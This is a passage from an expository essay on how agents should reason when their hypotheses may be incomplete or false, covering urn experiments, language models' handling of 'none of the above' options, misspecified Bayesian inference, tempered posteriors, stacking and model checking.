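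In one experiment, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched someone draw a ball from an urn 20 times, replacing it each time. Each ball carried a prize of 80 or 190 tokens, with each token worth 5 cents. The urn held 24 balls of the lower value and 36 of the higher, but the participants knew only what they had seen. They then estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. The two probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so any shortfall was implicitly reserved for prizes nobody had seen.

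Next, the experimenters brought out another urn, showed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. The participants estimated all the probabilities again.

About half of the 344 participants had been told at the start that the urn held "two and only two prizes". The other 193 had been warned that balls with new values might be added at any point. The warning made almost no difference to the gap participants left. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 left no gap, and only 6 of the 193 who had been warned left a positive one. After the surprise, 27 of those 193 (14%) left a positive gap, compared with 11% of the group that had been told there was just one new prize.

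There is some justification for reserving no probability for a new prize. After 20 draws in which both prizes had come up many times, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new one would also have been zero. But that estimate is valid only if nobody changes the urn, and the warned participants had reason to doubt this.

The participants who were warned seem to have taken some notice, since they asked about 136 tokens for a draw from the original urn, compared with 110 in the other group. Becker and colleagues interpret the higher price as hope about the unknown outweighing fear, but add that people tend to ask more for uncertain prospects whenever they are selling.

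The participants kept the old ratios fairly well. The true ratio of 80s to 190s was 0.67, and the average change in people's estimates of it was between −0.04 and 0.02 in each of the four groups (warned or not, high or low new prize). Their estimates fell by about 9 percentage points for the 80s and 12 for the 190s, close to the true falls of 8 and 12, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

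However, only 68 of 343 people kept the ratio exactly constant. Most of the rest changed it slightly, some up and some down. In the group that had been warned and then saw the high prize, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other, which is unlikely to be chance. The rule therefore describes the average participant better than it describes most individuals.

### Marbles of unknown colours

In the other experiment, participants estimated the reserve directly. At the University of Warwick, 174 people each drew from four virtual urns of 100 marbles, 30 times per urn, again with replacement. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen, and how many it held of all unseen colours combined. Becker and colleagues had planned for 300 participants but stopped early because of the Covid pandemic.

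This time people started with a large reserve, which fell by about 0.75 marbles with each draw and a further 8.4 with each new colour. After 30 draws, about a third of the participants still expected more colours. The people who left nothing for unseen prizes, which nobody had mentioned, might well have left something if the experimenters had given them a box to fill in. An agent that wants a reserve should probably make it an explicit entry in its list.

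The number of surprises people had met did not affect how much credence they reserved in the next urn. About half of them started with an urn of two colours and the rest with an urn of four, and the two groups' reserves in later urns followed nearly the same course. Becker and colleagues point out that this could be rational, since the participants had no indication that the urns were related. But they treated each urn as a fresh problem, unlike a scientist who reserves more credence because earlier theories in her field have failed.

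Ratios between known colours again stayed about the same on average when a new colour appeared. In the second urn, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio exactly constant when they saw a third colour. Of those, 46 changed neither estimate, perhaps because the screen had a button that filled in their last answers.

In the last urn, people took nearly all of the new colour's marbles from the three colours they already knew, which the ratios don't show. The average reserve only fell from 13 marbles to 11.7 when the fourth colour appeared, while the estimates for the known colours fell by about 5, 3 and 3. People gave the new colour about 12 marbles, which happens to be the true number. Wenmackers and Romeijn would instead have taken the new colour's prior from the reserve.

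Becker and colleagues consider this a bias of the kind support theory predicts. A new colour was already part of "colours not seen yet", so naming it should split the reserve without increasing the total. They add the new colour's estimate to the new reserve and divide the sum by the old reserve. In the last urn, this ratio averaged 1.25 for the second colour, 2.02 for the third and 2.23 for the fourth. They grant that people may also be learning about the urn, but argue that learning should matter less with more draws, so a growing ratio points to bias.

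That argument isn't convincing, because an unbiased agent can show the same trend. Under the rule Zabell derived for unknown species, with $\theta$ set to 1.8, an agent that has made 12 draws reserves 13 marbles in 100. If the next draw is a new colour, the agent gives it 6.8 marbles and still reserves 12.2, because finding one more colour is also evidence that there are others. Together these are 1.45 times the old reserve. If the new colour had come on the second draw, the total would have been only 1.15 times the old reserve. The participants' increases were larger than this, so they were probably unpacking as well as learning, but they were right not to shrink their reserves much.

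### When the old model stops applying

Constant ratios are weak evidence that people follow a rule, because someone who hardly thinks about the old colours will also keep their ratios constant. Becker (2023) acknowledges this problem in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the public registration of a follow-up experiment in which keeping the ratios constant could be a mistake.

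In it, 241 people drew 40 times from each of three urns, and knew that the contents might change. The change was possible after the 30th draw in the first urn, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. One group knew only this. The other also knew that any new mixture would have five equally likely colours. Suppose someone in the second group estimates 50 red marbles, 30 blue and 20 green, and then sees a yellow one. If she thinks the contents are the same, she should keep the ratio of red to blue at five to three. If she is convinced that they have changed, she should estimate 20 marbles of each of the five colours, including the one she hasn't seen.

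Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, report that people keep the ratios when the new world contains parts of the old one, but eventually replace their old model with a completely different one when a change of regime is possible. Steele and Stefánsson would recommend this, because a possible change of regime gives people a reason to think the old ratios no longer apply. The finding also makes mere inattention a less plausible explanation of the earlier results.

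These participants had more help than a scientist gets, though. The experimenters told them when a change was possible, and told half of them what the new mixture would look like. (How an agent can tell without such help that its model has failed is a separate problem.)

### Language models and "none of the above"

Researchers have run a rough equivalent of the fault-tree experiment on language models, using multiple-choice questions whose last option covers any answer not listed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 300 school arithmetic problems. The percentages below are how often it chose the right option.

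| | Last option "something else" | Last option "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Five options, answer always listed | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Five options, answer never listed | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Eleven options, answer always listed | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Eleven options, answer never listed | 11.3 | 12.0 |

"Something else" was always the correct answer among five options, so random guessing would have scored 20%, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. Changing the wording to "none of the above" nearly doubled its score, although the two phrases mean the same thing here. Support theory describes a similar effect of wording on people's judgments, but the wording made almost no difference when there were eleven options.

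Some of this drop could come from a sensible prior. Suppose a model gets 84% of its sums right, and one exam question in 50 has no correct answer among the listed options. The model works out a number that isn't listed. Either the right answer is listed and the model has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.16, or the right answer is missing, in which case an unlisted result is nearly certain. The probability that the answer is missing is then about

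$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.16} = 0.11,$$

so the model should assume it has made a mistake and choose a listed option. If one question in five had no listed answer, the probability would be 0.61, and it should choose "none of the above". A score near zero on questions whose answer is always missing may therefore reflect experience of ordinary exams, in which the answer is nearly always there.

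A low prior is probably not the whole explanation, because the weakness persists after models are trained to correct it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) used "none of the above" both as the right answer and as a wrong option. When it was the right answer, further training aimed at the weakness raised the models' accuracy to 57.7%, still well below their accuracy on ordinary questions.

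GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores aren't a good guide to theirs. The calculation above suggests that better models should find the arithmetic version easier. If a model gets only 1% of its sums wrong and gets a result that isn't listed, there is a 67% chance that the correct answer is missing, even if that happens in only one question in 50.

Even a perfect score on such a test would reveal little about whether a model sets aside a suitable probability for possibilities missing from its list. The test records only which option the model chose, so a model that gave "none of the above" a 45% probability and a wrong number 50% would score the same as one that gave "none of the above" 0%. The test also includes "none of the above" among the options, whereas an agent working on an open problem has to remember to add it.

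More importantly, these experiments are about overlooked possibilities rather than missing concepts. GPT-3.5 could have written down the unlisted number, the students knew that cars have ignition systems, and the people drawing marbles could have named more colours. Becker and colleagues note that a new colour is easy to fit into existing beliefs once it has appeared. A closer test of missing concepts would be to train a language model only on text from before a discovery, such as general relativity, and ask it how likely it is that the accepted theories of the time have left something out.

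## Learning when every available hypothesis is false

Even an agent that carefully reserves credence for missing hypotheses has to predict with the ones it has, and it may believe that all of those are false. Bayes' rule still gives an answer then.

### Where the credence goes

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time. The agent starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Its odds for 0.7 are now

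$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{50} = 1.3125^{50} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The agent is almost certain of something false. If someone offers it even money on heads, it will expect to gain 40 pence for every pound it stakes, but on average it will gain nothing. A coin with a bias of 0.7 had only about a 1 in 45,000 chance of landing heads so few times, so the agent has reason to doubt its model. But Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses, and 50 heads would have been far less likely with a bias of 0.2.

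Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. Let $g$ be the true distribution of each observation and $p_\theta$ the distribution according to hypothesis $\theta$. The KL divergence between them is

$$D(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x g(x) \log_2 \frac{g(x)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

If the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold, credence gathers on the hypotheses for which this is smallest. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however narrow,

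$$P\Big(D(g \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \min_{\theta'} D(g \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) + \varepsilon \;\Big|\; x_1, \dots, x_n\Big) \to 1.$$

This happens because each observation shifts the log odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences. For the coin, the divergence is 0.126 bits for 0.7 and 0.322 bits for 0.2, a difference of 0.196 bits per toss. Over 100 tosses that adds up to 19.6 bits, which multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by $2^{19.6}$, or about 800,000. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine how fast the credence concentrates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* covers learners whose actions affect the data.

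Berk showed by example that credence may never settle on one hypothesis if several are equally close. Suppose the agent considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as the fair coin's chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same factor, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten either way is typical, and it gives odds of about 4,800 to one for the hypothesis it favours. The lead will keep changing sides, so the agent will alternate for ever between being nearly certain of 0.7 and nearly certain of 0.3.

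The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence may be the wrong one for the agent's purposes. Jewson (2026) points out in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a hypothesis's penalty for an observation grows without limit as the probability it gave that observation approaches zero. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and jams one time in 100. Hypothesis A is that the coin is fair and the machine jams once in ten million tosses. Hypothesis B is that the machine jams one time in 100 and that 70% of the other tosses are heads. After 1,000 tosses with 495 heads, 495 tails and ten jams, the odds favour B by more than 100 million to one. An agent that only wanted to know whether the coin was fair would have done better with A.

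### What the credence could mean

If an agent knows that a coin's bias is neither 0.2 nor 0.7, the probability axioms require it to give both hypotheses zero credence. Scientists routinely break this rule. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend 2018) gives the example of a formula that relates a tropical storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum air pressure. Meteorologists derive the formula from assumptions they know are physically impossible, then estimate its parameters as if one set of values were true.

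Vassend proposes keeping the hypothesis as it is and reading $P(\theta)$ as the probability that $\theta$ is closer to the truth than anything else on the list. An alternative is to assign the credence to the proposition "0.7 is the best hypothesis on the list", which could be true. Vassend objects that this proposition doesn't specify how probable heads is, so there is no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule.

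What counts as "closer" then depends on what the agent wants. Suppose someone approximates the true curve of wind speed against pressure with a straight line, and knows that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. A builder who needs a structure to survive any storm cares about the line's largest error, and can rule out some very steep lines in advance. Someone who only wanted the line to be exactly right at some pressure, no matter which, would favour steep lines, since they are more likely to cross the curve somewhere. Vassend concludes that the rational prior depends partly on the agent's goals, which most Bayesians deny.

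The coin example shows a problem with combining this reading with Bayes' rule. Measured by KL divergence, 0.7 is closer than 0.2 to the true bias if that bias is above about 0.44. Someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely, and then saw 50 heads in 100 tosses, would be about 89% confident that the bias is above 0.44. Their odds that 0.7 is the closer hypothesis would therefore be about eight to one, whereas Bayes' rule gave 800,000 to one. Both calculations lead to near certainty with enough tosses, but Bayes' rule gets there much too fast. Vassend says that his reading may sometimes justify a different rule for updating, and the coin example suggests that it usually will.

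Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, answers the problem by reading every probability in a Bayesian model as hypothetical. $P(\theta)$ is the degree of belief the agent would have in $\theta$ if it supposed that one of the hypotheses on the list was true. This reading fits the figure of 800,000, because anyone who had seen the tosses and supposed that the bias was either 0.2 or 0.7 should be almost certain that it was 0.7. Sprenger adds that a catch-all hypothesis wouldn't solve the original problem. An agent that knows its model is false would have to give the catch-all all of its credence and would have none left to rank the other hypotheses.

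The agent still needs to get from the hypothetical belief to a real one. It wants to know how likely heads is on the next toss, but it has only what it would expect if one of its two hypotheses about the coin were true, and both are false. Sprenger compares the agent to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then corrects the answer from experience, but he leaves open how to make the correction. That is reasonable for an account of what the probabilities mean, but it leaves the agent without a prediction.

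Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth also ranks possible worlds by similarity to the actual one. In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto calls this basically correct but thinks the details need repair. The equivalence depends on how the agent makes the supposition. Vassend has the agent ask which hypothesis would hold in the most similar world where one of them is true, which gives the eight-to-one figure. Sprenger has the agent suppose the model first and then apply Bayes' rule, which gives the 800,000-to-one figure.

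### Believing models instead of propositions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks it is a mistake to treat beliefs about the world as attitudes to propositions that are simply true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" seems mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, and so that there are no mountains. Ngo therefore wants to reserve logic for claims inside a model and judge the model as a whole by how close it comes to the truth. We can then say that a sphere is a much better model than a flat Earth without calling either one true.

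Critics reply that approximation doesn't call for degrees of truth. "Sea level is everywhere within 15 kilometres of a sphere with a radius of 6,371 kilometres" is an ordinary true proposition that gives the error in kilometres. They also say that Bayesians already evaluate propositions inside models and compare the models, and that any model precise enough to calculate with can be written out as propositions. Ngo answers that scientists usually want a better model that combines the strengths of the old ones, and that making each claim more precise doesn't produce one.

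He seems right about that, but he admits that he has no definition of a degree of truth. Karl Popper's attempt at one failed, and the error scores used in machine learning depend on the data used to test the model. Part of the idea may survive. In an earlier draft, *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (2016), Vassend argues that Bayesianism can't easily accommodate approximate truth in an absolute sense, but can more easily accommodate one hypothesis being closer to the truth than another. Ngo's proposal explains why an agent can reasonably keep using a false model, but the owner of the coin can't yet use it to work out what odds to give.

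Many statisticians avoid the question. De Heide, in *Bayesian Learning*, calls them pragmatists, because they treat the probabilities as weights and not as degrees of belief. They still need a reason to use the weights that Bayes' rule produces. Jewson describes one that doesn't assume any hypothesis is true. Let $q$ be any way of spreading weight over the hypotheses, $\pi$ the prior and $y$ the data. The posterior is the $q$ that minimises

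$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] + D(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term measures how badly the hypotheses fit the data, averaged using the weights in $q$, and the second measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. In the coin example, the average misfit is 122.4 bits if the weights stay at half and half. Moving all the weight to 0.7 reduces the misfit to 112.6 bits and adds 1 bit for leaving the prior, so the total falls to 113.6 bits. This argument justifies Bayes' rule only for someone who accepts both terms and gives them equal importance.

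### When Bayes' rule misses the best hypothesis

Berk's theorem at least guarantees that the agent will end up with the best of its false hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which reaching that hypothesis can take an extremely long time and may never happen.

In their simplest example, a computer tosses a coin for each data point. On heads, it draws $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and sets $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, it sets both $x$ and $y$ to zero. The agent tries to predict $y$ from $x$ with polynomials of degree up to 50. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally large at every $x$. The best hypothesis is a flat line at zero, which is also the simplest and gives the right average for $y$ at every $x$.

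After 100 data points, the agent's average curve wiggled around the flat line and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, the agent did very well, even though those points lie exactly on the line it was supposed to find.

Grünwald and van Ommen got essentially the same result when they replaced the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 input variables, of which only four mattered. If the noise really was the same everywhere, Bayes' rule worked very well, and the extra variables made no difference. If half the points were exactly zero, it performed very badly and used far too many variables. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. They suspect it would never recover with infinitely many variables. They haven't proved this, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

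This happens because a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and an average can be closer to the truth than any hypothesis in it. Each polynomial has the same noise level at every $x$. But if many polynomials pass near zero at $x = 0$ and diverge elsewhere, their average prediction has a narrow spread at $x = 0$ and a wide one elsewhere, which matches the data. Halving the predicted spread at $x = 0$ doubles the probability density for every point that lies there, so Bayes' rule shifts weight to complicated curves that are individually poor.

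Such a mixture doesn't last when there are only two hypotheses about a coin, because the data soon favour one of them. It lasts much longer when there are many complicated curves to choose from, because there are always some coefficients that the data haven't yet determined.

This is consistent with the guarantee that a Bayesian's total predictive loss is never much worse than that of its best hypothesis. The guarantee measures loss as minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and by this measure the mixture does better than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about this kind of loss. It fails an agent that wants to predict $y$ with a small squared error, or to know how large its errors will be. They describe their example as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to see whether the same thing happens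 with real data.

### Making the data count for less

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}}{\int \pi(\theta')\, p(y \mid \theta')^{\eta}\, d\theta'}.$$

Raising the likelihood to a power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Statisticians call the result a tempered or generalised posterior. It is easiest to justify when a clerk has accidentally entered every observation twice. An agent that treats the entries as independent will be overconfident, and a power of one half corrects this exactly. In the coin example, a power of 0.15 reduces the odds from 800,000 to one to about eight to one, which agrees with the calculation about closeness.

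An agent can't usually work out the power this way. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data with a method called SafeBayes:

1. Pick a list of powers to try. They used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Score every hypothesis on the next observation by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave, and average the scores using the tempered posterior.
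4. Add up these averages over all the data and choose the power with the lowest total:

$$\hat{\eta} = \arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_\eta(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

Step 3 must take the logarithm before averaging. A standard Bayesian would average the probabilities first, which rewards a mixture for predicting better than its parts. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, which scores 1 bit, while the average of their separate scores is 1.32 bits. SafeBayes uses the 1.32, so it penalises powers at which the posterior predicts well only by mixing hypotheses that disagree. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the power in the standard Bayesian way, it came out close to 1 and didn't help.

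In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and the wiggles largely went away. Across the main experiments, it did far better than Bayes' rule when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right. With half the points stuck at zero, it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is as good as one could hope for because those points carry very little information.

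When the model is false, a standard 95% interval may contain the closest parameter value much less than 95% of the time. Several other methods that Jewson reviews choose the power to bring that rate to 95%. A single power generally can't do this for every parameter at once, so some recent methods also change the shape of the posterior.

Jewson also cites a 2025 result by Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson that gives the power a clearer meaning. They assume only how the average and variance of the data behave. In linear regression, this leads to a tempered posterior. For example, if the data scatter around the line with twice the variance the original model assumed, the right power is one half.

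However the agent chooses it, a fixed power only slows the agent down. At 0.15, the odds for the coin pass a million to one after about 680 tosses. An agent that knows both hypotheses are false may not want to become certain of either, however much data it gets. For this it can use the coarsened posteriors that Miller and Dunson introduced in 2018, which condition on having seen data close to the actual data, not on the exact data. In a common version, this is roughly the same as using a power of

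$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n},$$

which falls as the number of observations $n$ grows, so that the data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations. If $\alpha$ is 20 and half the tosses are heads, the odds for 0.7 never exceed about 15 to one. The agent has to choose $\alpha$ by judging how far from the truth its best hypothesis is likely to be. That is a hard judgement, but an agent that believes its model is false has already started to make it.

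### Stacking

Even at 15 to one, the agent still thinks heads has a 67% chance on the next toss. If it only wants good predictions, it can stop asking which hypothesis is best and look for the best mixture. Statisticians call this stacking. David Wolpert and Leo Breiman developed it in the 1990s, and in 2018 Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman adapted it to combine the predictions of Bayesian models. The agent chooses weights $w_k$ that are at least zero and sum to 1, so as to maximise

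$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}),$$

where $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after learning from all the others. Leaving out the observation stops a flexible model from earning weight by memorising the data.

The hypotheses about the coin have no parameters to fit, so the calculation is simple. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the best weights are 0.6 on the bias of 0.7 and 0.4 on the bias of 0.2. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is right even though both hypotheses are wrong.

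| | Weight on 0.7 after 100 tosses | Weight on 0.7 after 1,000 tosses | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.70 |
| Fixed power of 0.15 | 0.88 | almost 1 | 0.70 |
| Falling power, $\alpha = 20$ | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Stacking | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes 1,000 tosses, half of them heads.

A mixture can predict better than any hypothesis in it. This misled the agent with the polynomials, but stacking makes use of it. It is safer here because the agent chooses the mixture for the predictions it wants and doesn't treat the weights as beliefs. An agent that wants a small squared error can choose the weights by squared error, as Breiman did. Jewson mentions 2025 work by Shen and colleagues and by McLatchie and colleagues that brings such predictive goals into generalised updating. For instance, if the agent takes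 the formula that justified Bayes' rule and replaces the average misfit with the misfit of the mixture, its weights in the coin example will approach 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0.

The weights are good only for the question the agent used to choose them. If it treats 0.6 and 0.4 as credences and calculates the probability that the next ten tosses are all heads, it gets about 1 in 59, when the true figure is 1 in 1,024. The weights may also fail when conditions change, because they depend on how the models' errors happened to cancel out in past data. If someone bends the coin so that it lands heads 60% of the time, the agent has to estimate the weights again from new tosses, because neither hypothesis describes how bending a coin affects it.

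## Noticing that a model has failed and replacing it

After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the agent used Bayes' rule and became almost certain that the coin had a bias of 0.7. Its credences didn't show that both of its hypotheses were bad. They would have been the same if both hypotheses had made the data a million times less probable, because the ratio between the two probabilities would not have changed. To find out that all its hypotheses are bad, an agent has to check how well each one fits the data, not just which one fits better.

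### Predictive checks

The statistician George Box proposed a way to do this in a 1980 paper, "Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness". He was happy to use Bayes' rule for estimating quantities within a model, but thought that criticising the model needed a separate test:

1. Work out how probable each possible result is according to the whole model, averaging over its hypotheses with their prior credences.
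2. Once the result is in, add up the probabilities of every result that is no more probable than that one.
3. If the total is very small, doubt the model.

If the agent puts even odds on 0.2 and 0.7, the probability of exactly 50 heads is about 1 in 150,000. All results at least as improbable, such as 45 or 95 heads, have a total probability of about 1 in 49,000, so the agent should doubt its model.

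Box's check depends heavily on the prior. If the agent had thought every bias equally likely, it would have given every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1 in 101, so no count could have made it suspicious.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend checking the model after fitting it. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates a new data set of the same size, and repeats this many times. It then picks some feature of the data, $T$, and asks how often the simulations match or exceed the real value:

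$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{sim}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big).$$

If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, the model can't reproduce that feature. For the coin, nearly all the simulations use a bias of 0.7, and almost none produces as few as 50 heads.

No threshold for $p$ works for every purpose, though people often treat a value below 0.05 or above 0.95 as a warning. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. After ten million tosses, a model that treats the coin as fair will fail the check by more than six standard deviations, although the model is accurate enough for almost any use. Gelman and Shalizi assume that their models are false, so they run checks to learn how a model fails and whether the failure matters.

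The agent also has to choose the right feature of the data to check. If a machine makes a coin alternate strictly between heads and tails, 100 tosses will include 50 heads, which fits a fair coin perfectly. But the coin changes face 99 times, and a fair coin would do so about 50 times. The agent can discover this mismatch without an alternative hypothesis, which is the great advantage of predictive checks, but only if it thinks to count the changes. Running many checks isn't a safe substitute for choosing the right one, because 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

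Another weakness is that the check uses the same data twice. An agent that allows every bias and sees 90 heads will fit a bias of about 0.9, simulate about 90 heads, and pass. It can avoid this by checking the model on data it didn't use for fitting.

### Changing the prior after a surprise

A failed check gives an agent a reason to look for another model, but doesn't determine which one to adopt. The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for choosing one in "Modeling the Change of Paradigm" (2012). His agent has several priors, each a complete set of credences about the world, and gives each a weight $\rho$. It also has a threshold $\varepsilon$.

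1. The agent acts on the prior with the greatest weight, $\pi$.
2. When it learns that $A$ has happened, it looks up $\pi(A)$, the probability it had given to $A$.
3. If $\pi(A)$ is above $\varepsilon$, it keeps $\pi$ and updates by Bayes' rule.
4. If not, it drops $\pi$ and chooses whichever prior $\pi'$ has the highest value of $\rho(\pi') \times \pi'(A)$. Then it updates that one on $A$.

Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.9 on a coin being fair and 0.1 on it being biased, with a 0.9 probability of heads, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If the agent learns that four tosses all landed heads, it keeps the fair-coin prior and still gives heads a probability of 0.5, because a fair coin would land this way with probability 0.063, which is above $\varepsilon$. For five heads in five tosses, that probability is 0.031, so the agent reconsiders. It multiplies each weight by the probability of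 five heads, which gives 0.9 × 0.031 = 0.028 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059 for the biased coin. It therefore switches to the biased coin and gives heads a probability of 0.9. An ordinary Bayesian would average the two hypotheses and give heads a probability of 0.72 after four tosses and 0.77 after five.

This captures how abruptly people sometimes change their minds. But if the agent hears about the tosses one at a time, it never reconsiders, because each head has a probability of 0.5 under the fair-coin prior. More importantly, the agent can only choose among priors it already has. If its only options are that the coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, and it is acting on 0.7, then after 50 heads in 100 tosses it will reject 0.7, look for something better, and choose 0.7 again.

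### When actions hide the failure

Surprises and failed checks both require evidence that the bad model predicts badly, and an agent's own actions may prevent it from ever seeing such evidence. Suppose a shop sells $12 - 2p$ items a day on average at a price of $p$ pounds. The owner wrongly assumes that raising the price by a pound loses only one sale a day, so that sales are $a - p$, and tries to learn $a$. Under this assumption, the best price is $a/2$, ignoring costs.

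At £4 the shop sells four items a day, so the owner concludes that $a$ is 8 and that £4 is the best price. Sales match the forecast exactly, so checking average sales will never show that the model is wrong. The shop takes £16 a day, but at £3 it would sell six items and take £18.

Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined it in 2016, building on Berk's theorem that credence concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. In equilibrium, an agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it gives credence only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth on the data its actions produce. When there are several agents, this has to hold for each of them. The shop owner's beliefs fit the data perfectly, but in other equilibria an agent's beliefs fit imperfectly and no hypothesis it considers fits better. The owner could discover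 that the model is wrong by trying £3 for a week. The model predicts five sales a day at that price, but the shop would make six, and no value of $a$ fits both six sales at £3 and four at £4.

### Observations the agent thought impossible

Halpern and colleagues, who analysed the cobra bounty, study the same trap for an agent whose hypotheses are causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. The agent acts by setting some variables and then observes others. Factors outside the model may vary randomly from one period to the next.

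Halpern and colleagues' agent has a credence in each model. For every set of models, she also has a backup belief, which is what she would believe if she learned that the truth was in that set. When she makes an observation, she rules out all the models that gave it a probability of zero. If any model she gave some credence to is left, she applies Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she adopts her backup belief for the set of models that remain. Halpern and colleagues regard these backups as an analyst's description of how she will react, not as anything she has in mind. This makes the theory more realistic, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to know what to believe next.

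The governor in their story uses the equation $S = 1 - H$, where $S$ is the snake population and $H$ is 1 if people hunt snakes. In the true model, $B$ is 1 if people breed them:

$$S = 1 - H + 2B.$$

The bounty sets both $H$ and $B$ to 1, and the resulting population of 2 is impossible in the governor's model. He therefore switches to a backup belief, which Halpern and colleagues assume is the true model, and withdraws the bounty. Without the bounty, the wrong equation and the true one would both have given a population of 1, and he would have kept believing the wrong one.

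Their other story is about an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The true model and the tribe's model both predict a sunrise after the ritual, so each dawn fits the tribe's belief. The tribe assigns a value of 9 to a morning with both the ritual and a sunrise, and expects a value of 0 if it skips the ritual. Since it is certain of its model, it sees nothing to learn by skipping a day, even though doing so once would be enough to refute the belief.

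Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one given her beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. They prove that she will always reach a steady state if chance plays no part and the true model is among those her backups cover, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. But the ritual is also a steady state, so reaching one doesn't mean that she has found the truth.

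If chance does play a part, she may never settle. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between left and right, and each really succeeds half the time. She considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%. In the other, these rates are reversed. When she chooses right and succeeds half the time, she becomes confident in the model that favours left. She then chooses left, succeeds half the time again, and becomes confident in the model that favours right, so she switches back and forth forever.

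No single outcome is impossible in either model, so she never turns to her backup beliefs. An agent should begin to doubt its model before seeing something the model rules out, and a predictive check would catch the problem here. Whenever she is confident, she expects to succeed about 75% of the time. If she succeeds only 50 times in 100 such attempts, the probability under her model of 50 or fewer successes is about 1 in 15 million.

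### Failures that more data cannot reveal

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) shows that a false causal model can fit unlimited data on all the variables an agent knows about. Suppose an MBA has no effect on earnings, but ability and social skills both make people more likely to get one and to earn more. Job experience also raises earnings. A business school draws an employee's attention to experience. She can see that experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same earnings. In the only causal model of these three variables that fits the data, both experience and an MBA raise earnings.

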